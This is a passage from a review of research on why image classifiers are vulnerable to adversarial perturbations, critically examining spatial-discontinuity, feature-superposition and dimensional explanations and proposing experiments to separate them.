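The total in the four-region example is a simple sum. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on whether another has changed. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this as well. They treated each perturbed pixel as a player whose aim is to raise the wrong class's score relative to the correct one. For a group of pixels S, they defined the interaction as

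I(S) = (Shapley value of S as a single player) − (sum of the Shapley values of its pixels)

They read a positive value as cooperation and a negative one as conflict.

The formula doesn't quite measure that. Suppose an attack works only if pixels a and b both change, and a third pixel has no effect. The Shapley rule gives a and b half the credit each, and gives the pair all of it when they are treated as one player. The interaction is therefore 1 − (½ + ½) = 0, although neither pixel has any effect without the other. The formula gives a nonzero value only when the combined effect also involves pixels outside the group.

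Wang and colleagues then merged neighbouring pixels with strong interactions into larger and larger components. The components often cut across the objects in the picture, and one covered a girl's neck, hair and other areas. Adversarial training raised the share of components that lay mainly on the foreground object from 56–69% in ordinarily trained networks to 79–90%. It also raised the share that worked mainly by lowering the correct class's score, from 32–63% to 48–83%. Attacks on adversarially trained networks thus seem to act more on the object and to rely more on suppressing evidence for the correct class.

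These results can't show whether neighbouring regions oppose each other. To save computation, Wang and colleagues calculated interactions only between neighbours, so there is no comparison with distant pixels. They also merged pixels by the strength of the interaction, regardless of its sign, and don't report how often neighbours conflict.

However, interactions between regions can create jumps in maps made by removing one region at a time. Regions that can substitute for each other seem unimportant in such a map, while two regions that an attack needs together are each credited with the whole effect. The map could therefore contain sharp jumps even if the perturbation acts on all the regions equally.

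### Attention maps and causal filters under attack

Other researchers have looked for changes in what a network relies on. Wu and colleagues used attention rollout and a version of it that takes gradients into account. Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights from layer to layer to estimate how much information each patch passes on to the answer. Both methods highlighted the head and beak in a clean photograph of an eagle, but the gradient version highlighted the edges of the image when given an adversarial example.

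The shift in attention was observed in a few pictures, and its frequency was not measured. Attention also doesn't establish a causal effect, because a patch can receive a lot of attention and still carry values that hardly change the answer. Only removing the patch would reveal its effect.

Their detector is a single linear layer trained on the transformer's internal features to separate clean from adversarial images, and it doesn't use these maps. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, was between 0.92 and 1.00 for the six attacks on three transformers, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for an existing method. This success against a fixed set of attacks doesn't establish the explanation that inspired the detector.

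Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, measured effects by intervening on filters instead of regions. A filter in a convolutional network responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image. Debbi removed the filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A filter counted as causal if removing it lowered that probability. The main test used 6,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of eight brightness steps.

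The results differed sharply between attacks. After FGSM, many causal filters became non-causal and vice versa. After the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random starting point, no filters were causal. Debbi describes the effects after PGD as similar to those in a typical clean image of the predicted class, until the perturbation budget reached 16 and the effects resembled those of BIM.

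The filters more likely went missing because Debbi measured effects in probabilities than because two nearly identical attacks fooled the network by different means. Probabilities barely change once a network is very confident. With two classes, lowering the difference between their scores from 1 to 0 reduces the probability of the leading class from 0.73 to 0.50, but lowering it from 20 to 19 changes the probability by less than one part in 100 million. If BIM pushed the images far past the decision boundary, the network would be so confident in the wrong answer that every filter would seem to have no effect. Any map of image regions measured in probabilities would have the same problem.

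Debbi also compared each image's filter effects with those of the most confidently classified image of every class. For 4,211 of the 6,000 clean photographs, the photograph's own class was among the five best matches. After targeted PGD, the predicted class was among the five best matches for only 855 images. This is hard to reconcile with the description of PGD as leaving the filter effects similar. A test that required such a match would also reject 30% of the clean photographs.

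A similar test on CIFAR-10 bears more directly on whether changed effects cause errors. Of 10,000 clean images, 8,986 had filter effects that correlated at 0.5 or more with those of the typical image. After untargeted BIM with a budget of 24 brightness steps, only 1,586 did. Yet Debbi reports that the attack changed the label of only 1,049 images. At least 7,365 attacked images must therefore have kept their label despite having correlations below 0.5, compared with about 1,000 clean images below that threshold. If these figures are right, an attack can greatly change a network's causal effects without changing its answer.

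The low success rate is suspicious, though. Debbi attributes it to CIFAR-10's resilience, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified almost every image at a third of that budget. The attack may not have worked properly, so the result is only weak evidence.

### Masks that stay the same

An earlier study seems to contradict all of these. In *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017) proposed that the important pixels stay the same when an attack changes the classifier's answer. They used a second network to draw a mask for each CIFAR-10 image, predicting which pixels matter. This network had been trained to find pixels that increase the classifier's loss when replaced with noise. A third network then guessed the object's class from the mask alone.

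Adversarial images kept the class of their original mask in 86.3% of cases after FGSM, 87.8% after JSMA, which alters a few influential pixels, and 99.7% after CW. Nguyen and colleagues used this to detect attacks by checking whether the mask and the image received the same label. The method caught between 86% and 96% of adversarial examples made for the same classifier, but it accepted only 61.4% of clean images, partly because the third network classified only 60% of clean masks correctly.

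Stable masks may not count against the spatial account, even though the classifier's answer changed while the map of important pixels didn't. The second network drew each new mask from the adversarial image without anyone corrupting the image's pixels again. An attack on the classifier need not fool that network, which may have drawn the same mask it would draw for the clean image. The pixels' real effects on the classifier could therefore have changed without changing the masks. A mask can also keep its overall class while its neighbouring values become more uneven.

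These studies conflict less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues examined attention, Debbi removed filters, and Nguyen and colleagues predicted masks. None of them measured how the effects of neighbouring regions differ, so their results neither confirm nor contradict what Ren and colleagues found.

### Text, tables and shuffled pixels

The spatial account requires inputs whose regions have neighbours. A loan application has columns for income, age and postcode, but their order is arbitrary. A small change to several columns might still mislead a classifier, and one could measure the effect of each, but whether those effects were discontinuous would depend on the order of the columns. The observation about sparsity would still apply, since one can count the columns that support the wrong answer in any order.

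Because text has an order, adjacent words could serve as neighbouring regions, but ordinary sentences already contain many jumps. In "not a bad film", the word "bad" is negative on its own, and "not" reverses it. An attacker also has to replace whole words or characters, so text has no direct equivalent of a faint perturbation. To cover text, the account would have to explain how adversarial jumps differ from those that grammar produces.

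The arbitrary order of columns leads to a stronger objection, which also applies to images. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel. If we shuffle the pixels of all images in the same way and shuffle the first layer's weights to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. It has the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples, with their pixels shuffled, but different pixels are now neighbours. In the four-region example, reordering the attacked effects as 1.9, 1.7, −0.9 and −1.8 reduces the summed jumps from 9.8 to 3.7, while the total stays at 0.9 and the answer stays wrong.

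Spatial discontinuity can't be the general cause of adversarial examples, because logistic regression and fully connected networks have them too, and neither uses the spatial arrangement of the pixels. It could still contribute in networks that do use it. A convolutional network combines nearby pixels first. A vision transformer receives its patches as a set, each with a code for its position, and may learn to treat neighbouring patches differently from distant ones. Some other mechanism would still have to explain the vulnerability that these networks share with logistic regression.

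### An experiment to separate cause from symptom

The most direct test would be to attack the same vision transformer in several ways with the same budget. The experimenter would measure each patch's effect by leaving out its token, and would use the difference between the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival, not probabilities, so that high confidence couldn't hide the effects. The attacks would be:

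1. *Ordinary*: PGD raises the loss as usual.
2. *Smooth*: PGD maximises L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · J(x + δ), where J is the sum of the jumps between neighbouring patches and λ sets how heavily they count.
3. *Shuffled*: the same, except that J adds up the differences between randomly paired patches that aren't neighbours.
4. *Harmless*: the attack makes J as large as possible while keeping the correct label and the original difference between the scores.

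If the smooth attack succeeded about as often as the ordinary one while keeping the jumps at the level of the clean image, discontinuity wouldn't be necessary for the error. If it failed, the shuffled attack would help to explain why, since any extra demand makes an attack harder. A failure of both would suggest that uneven effects matter, but not whether the patches are neighbours. The result would favour the spatial account only if the smooth attack did clearly worse than the shuffled one. The harmless attack tests whether large jumps are enough to cause an error. If it easily produced maps as jagged as those of ordinary adversarial examples, large jumps wouldn't be enough.

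The calculation is feasible but takes a lot of computation. A photograph with 196 patches needs 197 runs of the network for each map, or about 4,000 for a 20-step attack, plus the gradient computations. Sampling a few pairs of patches at each step would reduce the total.

To guard against misleading results, researchers could stop every successful attack when the wrong class leads by the same amount, since a map may change as an image moves away from the decision boundary. They could also map ordinary photographs that the network misclassifies without any attack. If the effects in these photographs were as discontinuous as those in adversarial examples with the same lead, the discontinuity would be a sign of misclassification, whatever its cause.

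## 2022 to 2026: interference between features that share neurons

Logistic regression and fully connected networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations even though they ignore the arrangement of the pixels, so a general explanation cannot depend on that arrangement. One candidate is how networks store information.

A layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of activations, one per neuron. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each property a network detects, such as a curve or a dog's snout, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. They call these properties features. Ilyas and colleagues used the word more broadly, to mean any function of the image.

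A layer with m neurons has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer represents more than m features by using directions that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also require that some decoder can recover each feature's value from the activations. They point out that a neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition if the features' directions are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with individual neurons.

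### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have values x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activations are h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. Later layers can read a feature by projecting h onto its direction:

reading of feature 1 = v₁ · h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

A unit step along v₁ therefore raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and lowers the other two readings by 0.5, a side effect called interference. When only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each with a value of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network underestimates both. The arrangement works well only if the features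 are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images.

With more features, each overlap can be small, but there are many of them. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 or −0.1, and the network subtracts 0.2 from every reading before the ReLU. On an ordinary image, one or two of the others might be present at full strength. They add at most 0.2 to the target's reading, and the subtraction removes it. An attacker changes all 100 by 0.05, upward where the overlap is positive and downward where it is negative. The false reading is 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and 0.3 remains after the subtraction, although the target is absent from the image. If the 100 changes had random signs, they would typically add up to about 0.05, which the subtraction would remove.

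This is the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues described, with overlaps in place of weights. Gorton and Lewis add that an attacker can exploit the overlaps at every layer, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. But an attacker can change features only by changing pixels, so the argument also requires that a faint change to the image can move many features in the right directions at once.

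### The first toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed the link to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is usually slightly negative, which removes weak interference. When most features were present at once, the networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and then in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle, with the feature directions 120 degrees apart.

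Without superposition, the reading of the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is now a small overlap, so an attacker can also change the reading through the other inputs. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition remains the best strategy even with unlimited training data, as long as the features are sparse, so unlike overfitting, it would not go away with more examples.

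Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with perturbations whose Euclidean length was 10% of the average input's. Gradient attacks worked badly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, which left no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

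A rough calculation that ignores the ReLU gives a similar result. If k features with directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the most effective perturbation of a given Euclidean length moves a feature's reading √(k/m) times as far as it would without overlap. That factor is 1.22 for the triangle and 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. An attacker limited by the max norm gains more. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.2, so changing every feature by the same small amount could move one reading about 21 times as far as changing that feature alone.

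Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that there were already compelling theories that don't involve it. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only with perturbations 80% as long as the input.

### Varying superposition and varying robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments to test causation in both directions between superposition and robustness. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied superposition by training 30 networks on data in which the chance that a feature is present ranged from 100% to 10%. They then trained a second set of networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs to vary robustness. They attacked both sets with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise so that the ReLUs had nonzero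 gradients.

Sparser data led to more features per dimension, and vulnerability rose too, except for a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with the calculated attacks, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. The relationship also held in reverse, as adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one pair of networks they examined closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

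Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the networks in the first experiment were solving different problems. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the effect they found, because when fewer features are present, fewer ReLUs are active and the attack has less to act on. The adversarially trained networks allow a comparison without this problem, since they differ in superposition from ordinary networks trained on the same data. But they were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

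Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, some ordinarily and some adversarially with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1, 3 or 5. They could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because the true features of such networks are unknown and there is no established way to vary their superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of directions allowed per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with smaller errors. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

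If adversarial training made the activations vary along fewer dimensions, an autoencoder could reconstruct them more accurately even if the features in those dimensions overlapped as much as before.

Gorton and Lewis expected that attacks exploiting interference would activate more dictionary directions. In the last of the four blocks of layers they examined, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. Another possible explanation for the PGD increase is that the autoencoder needs more directions for any image unlike those it was trained on. Comparing adversarial images with equally unusual ones that don't fool the network would help separate these explanations.

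### Predicting the perturbation

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification instead of reconstruction. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and computes the score of class c as w_c · h. Because a known rule determines the label from the input, they could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing the correct label.

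To move an input from class j to class t, the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length satisfies

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_j)

The attacker changes each input number in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the difference between the two class vectors. Suppose the class vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack is from the first class to the second. If a third class has direction (0.71, 0.71), the attacker leaves its evidence unchanged. In a network where the third direction is (0.71, −0.71) instead, the attacker lowers that evidence strongly. Both networks compress three classes into two dimensions, so the attack depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the amount of compression.

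The perturbations PGD found closely matched the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But the formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network, and it would also hold if the features didn't overlap. The match therefore shows that overlaps shape the attack, but it doesn't show that the attack succeeds because of them.

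To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes per dimension. The table shows accuracy under an attack with a budget of 0.2.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone can't explain the decline, because accuracy stayed at 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but fell to 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, since any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

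Superposition can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but the effect depends on how tightly the features are packed and on what the network does with the readings. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, though not necessary. The sufficiency claim is too strong if it means that every case of superposition creates vulnerability. In the 120-degree example, each feature's reading is 1.5 times the feature's value minus half the sum of all three values. That sum is the same for all three features, so the largest feature always has the largest reading, and a classifier that picks the largest reading is never wrong.

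The work on transfer addresses a weakness of the geometric accounts, which couldn't explain why separately trained networks would make the same mistakes. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on data with different correlations between features. They expected the networks to arrange features that often occur together so that those features interfere as little as possible. Stronger correlations should then leave fewer good arrangements.

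With uncorrelated features, the networks learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the features in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues also prove that two networks whose features and class vectors differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. This is unsurprising, because the rotation cancels out in a linear network and the two compute the same function. Their experiment is more informative. It shows that correlations in the data can push separately trained networks toward the same function, including its weaknesses, which fits the partial transfer of attacks found between real networks.

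### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of several classifiers. For each successful attack, they compared how the perturbation changed each class's score with how that class's vector aligned with the difference between the target's vector and the original class's. They calculated the alignment using only the weights of the final layer. They left out the original and target classes, whose score changes follow from the goal of the attack.

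In one example, an attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as expected from the weights. The table gives results for vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between class vectors, and correlation compares the two lists. Common corruptions include blur, noise and weather effects. The attack was PGD with a max-norm budget of 2/255.

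| Dimensions | Overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Common corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell in the same way on three other datasets and with two other architectures. But a high correlation in a very narrow layer is partly due to the narrowness itself. When the layer has only two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attack can't raise one score without changing the others in a set pattern.

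Accuracy under attack tests more directly whether the overlaps cause the errors, and it hardly changed. The toy model would predict a large gain in robustness from two dimensions to ten, but the two-dimensional network still classified about 20% of its originally correct images correctly under attack, compared with about 15% for the ten-dimensional one. An overlap of 0.12 is also about as low as it can usefully go, since ten vectors spaced as far apart as possible have cosines of −0.11. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from reduced capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images fell with clean accuracy and accuracy under attack didn't. The figures also suggest that overlap between the class vectors isn't the main source of the vulnerability.

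Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, since widening the last layer does not remove it. Stevinson and colleagues leave those layers to future work because studying them requires finding the features first.

They also trained vision transformers without a narrow layer. As they increased the weight decay, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training can therefore produce the same pattern as a narrow layer. However, the correlation measures what an attack looks like, not how often it succeeds.

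Networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes similarly, with "cat" near "dog", for example. That similarity disappeared in networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from a transformer pretrained on 14 million images. These networks classified nearly every image correctly and spaced the classes evenly, in an order that varied between runs. If attacks still transfer between networks this accurate, the pattern the networks share must come from somewhere other than the class vectors.

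### What adversarial training discards

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models but did not establish why. Their intuition was that ordinary training minimises average interference, while adversarial training minimises the worst case. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes more specifically that adversarial training makes a network lose its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store.

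Elimadi used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and tested four levels of sparsity between 0.78 and 0.90. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the ordinary ones at each level. To find out which features they dropped, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The small ones stood for non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

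Elimadi suggests two intuitive reasons why the network drops non-robust features, but does not prove them. First, the network must reconstruct the original input from the perturbed one, so every feature that the attack reverses adds to the loss. Ignoring such a feature avoids that added loss. Second, non-robust features interfere more with the other features. The dropped features had higher average interference than the retained ones, which tended to form antipodal pairs.

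Elimadi's choice of feature sizes makes the main result much less surprising. At a sparsity of 0.9, the attack's budget is roughly five times the full value of a small feature, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. Ignoring a small feature adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with 36 for a large one. The finding that ordinary networks dropped no features depends on a generous threshold, which counts a feature as represented if its weights have a length of at least 0.01, whereas a fully represented feature has a length of about 1.

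The evidence about interference is weaker still. Elimadi rescaled the weights before measuring interference, so a feature that had almost vanished counted as much as any other. The measurement was also made after training, when the features had already disappeared, so it can't show that interference made them disappear.

Elimadi acknowledges that reconstructing artificial features only approximates the classification problems for which Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features. But the result matches their two-input example, in which adversarial training shrank the weight on a faint but reliable input almost to zero. That example involved no superposition, because the classifier had a single output and nothing to compress.

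If adversarial training discards fragile features, a network may become robust because those features are gone, and superposition may drop only because the network has fewer features to represent. This possibility is a problem for the argument that superposition causes vulnerability, and the experiments showing that changing a network's robustness changes its superposition can't rule it out.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the entropy of sparse-autoencoder activations to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference. A layer with fewer neurons than that counts as being in superposition. Adversarial training could increase the number of features when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, but reduced it when the task was complex relative to the network's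 capacity. If robustness required less superposition, the number of features should have fallen in both cases.

### Can superposition explain everything?

Gorton and Lewis list six adversarial phenomena and write that superposition seems sufficient, in theory, to explain all the ones they know of. The table compares the explanations with the evidence. Its explanation of transfer comes from Elhage and colleagues and from Stevinson and colleagues.

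| Phenomenon | Explanation from superposition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | Many small changes to overlapping features add up | Tested in toy models; not confirmed in image classifiers |
| Perturbations look like noise | The overlapping features may be unrelated to one another | Argued only |
| Perturbations transfer | Similar data leads to similar arrangements of features | Tested in toy models; similar arrangements observed in some image classifiers |
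| Adversarial training is difficult and costs accuracy | Less superposition leaves room for fewer features | Fewer features in toy models; the link to accuracy is argued |
| Robust networks are easier to interpret | Each neuron can respond to a single feature | Indirect, from sparse autoencoders |
| Networks can learn from wrongly labelled adversarial images | The perturbations contain combinations of useful features | Argued only |

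Logistic regression can be vulnerable without superposition. The classifier of 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled almost every time has no hidden layer in which features could share neurons. It combines hundreds of pixels into a single score, but no decoder could recover the pixels from that score, so it doesn't meet the definition of superposition. Gorton and Lewis claim only that superposition is at least one cause and might be the main one.

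The account may also explain too much. Interference that many networks share would explain why ordinary perturbations transfer, and interference peculiar to one network would explain why Nakkiran's perturbations fooled their target but hardly any other network. Both explanations are plausible, but to test them, researchers would have to measure the features of two networks and predict which perturbations would transfer before running the attack. So far, they have done such tests only in toy models.

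Superposition is compatible with the linearity account. Linearity explains how small changes to many inputs add up, but not why a network would give weight to inputs that have little to do with the class. In a network with fewer neurons than features, some of those weights would be a side effect of storing more features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the arrangement of the features determines which directions the network is sensitive to.

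How this explanation relates to non-robust features is less settled. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a feature's robustness depends on the data and the perturbation budget, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that it depends on how a network stores the feature. In the second view, the same feature could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them. One way to separate these views would be to train networks of different widths on the same images, measure the overlap in every layer, and see whether accuracy under attack rises as the overlap falls. Stevinson and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 for the last layer only, where a fivefold drop in overlap made almost no difference to accuracy under attack.

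## 2023 to 2026: explanations from dimension

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has neurons. Other researchers have attributed adversarial examples to a different mismatch in dimension, either between a network's inputs and its outputs or between the set of images that a network classifies as cats and the set that people would call cats.

### The invariance of dimension

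Badger (2023), in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, argues that adversarial examples are near-discontinuities in the mapping from input to output, and that a theorem of topology makes them unavoidable. The theorem states that no continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse exists between spaces of different dimension.

A map that is continuous in both directions can't turn a line into a square, because it would preserve the number of pieces left when a point is removed. Removing a point from the middle of a line leaves two pieces, but removing a point from a square leaves one. A map from more dimensions to fewer, such as a classifier, can't be both continuous and one-to-one, even if its inverse is discontinuous.

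Badger applies this to a network that turns thousands of pixel values into ten class scores. If the network gives every image its own output, it behaves like a one-to-one map. A true one-to-one map between these spaces would have to be discontinuous, so a continuous network that approximates one must change very steeply somewhere.

Badger also claims, wrongly, that such a map would jump at every point. A one-to-one map from a plane onto a line can be continuous at a chosen point if it sends ever smaller rings around that point to ever smaller intervals around zero. The difference matters because adversarial examples exist near almost every image, and the theorem guarantees only that the map jumps somewhere.

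### Whether classifiers are one-to-one

To test the premise, Badger compared a trained classifier's outputs for every pair of images in a dataset and recorded the smallest difference. This difference was 5.35 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.92 for MNIST, 0.85 for CIFAR-10, and 0.016 for CIFAR-100 with duplicate images removed. No two images shared an output, so Badger calls the classifiers effectively one-to-one over their data.

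Almost any function would pass this test. Multiplying each pixel by a random weight and adding the results will almost certainly give different totals for a finite set of different images, yet this function is linear and has no jumps. The theorem applies to whole spaces, and Badger concedes that classifiers are not one-to-one over all possible inputs. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) gives direct evidence of this, using a network in which an image's content can be altered without changing any of the numbers the final classifier receives.

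Logistic regression is a further difficulty. It gives many different images the same score, and because that score is linear in the pixels, it has no near-discontinuity either. Yet the model is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### Measuring near-discontinuity

Badger's experiments compared how far a network's output moves after an FGSM perturbation and after random noise:

r = (output change ÷ input change, for the attack) / (output change ÷ input change, for noise)

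All changes are sums of absolute differences. If the attack and the noise each change the input by 1, and the output changes by 10 under the attack and 0.5 under the noise, then r = 20. At a true discontinuity, r would grow without limit as the perturbations shrank. But a large r alone doesn't show a discontinuity, because a continuous linear score with 784 inputs and weights of equal size has an r of about √784, or 28, at every perturbation size.

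In fully connected networks, the ratio r grew for classifiers as the perturbation shrank, but not for an autoencoder whose layers were all at least as wide as its input. Autoencoders with a narrow middle layer fell between the two, and r was higher when that layer was narrower. r also grew little for a diffusion model.

These results fit the theory, but the models' tasks could also explain them. An autoencoder has to reproduce its input, so its output should move about as far as its input in every direction that matters, whereas a classifier has to give very different outputs to a shirt and a coat that look alike.

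Another of Badger's experiments supports this second reading. It tested the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the part that turns 100 random numbers into an image. The ratio grew sharply in the trained generator but very little in the same generator before training. An autoencoder whose layers narrowed about as much also showed far less growth than the trained generator. Badger concludes that GAN training caused the near-discontinuity, so a difference in dimension isn't enough to cause one.

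Adversarial examples may not require a network to lose dimensions from layer to layer. *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) studies them in networks that can be run backward from output to input, which don't lose dimensions between layers. A defender of the dimension-loss theory could still attribute the misclassification to the last step, which reduces thousands of numbers to one label.

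### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class. The manifold for "cat" is the set of all possible images to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. Most of these images needn't look like cats, or like anything recognizable.

To sample the manifold, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the "cat" probability, keeping every pixel in its valid range, until the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting set in two ways.

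The participation ratio measures how evenly the images vary across directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the set's principal directions, it equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3, while 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates dimension from the distances between each image and its closest and second-closest neighbours in the sample. The two distances become more similar as the dimension increases. The second is typically 1.41 times the first in two dimensions, 1.035 times in 20 and 1.0014 times in 500. When the sample is too small, the method underestimates the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

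| Model and images | Participation ratio, model | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest neighbours, model | Nearest neighbours, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images (3,072 values) | about 2,650 | 10–11 | at least 412 | 21–23 |
| CLIP, full size (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
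| Ordinary ImageNet network (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, so Salvatore and colleagues used a similarity score of 0.6 as the threshold instead of a probability. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". A string of random letters produced a manifold of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both manifolds looked like noise.

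A network confidently assigns to a class exponentially many images that no person would put there. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

### Why a region of high dimension lies close to everything

A fly in a room is usually closer to a sheet hung across the room than to a single wire, because the sheet extends in more directions. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise by treating the manifold as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. If the ellipsoid's centre and a test image are both random, the expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is roughly

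(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second applies only if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in the other directions.

For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. The first term is about 509 when d = 20, close to the expected squared distance of 512 between two random images, and falls to 2 when d = 3,060. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

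However, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of at most 1.74. The model therefore explains why a high-dimensional region is closer than a low-dimensional one, but not why it is as close as adversarial examples are. Distance also depends on the region's size, which the participation ratio doesn't measure, because shrinking a set leaves its ratio unchanged. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1, for example, would be at a squared distance of about 468.

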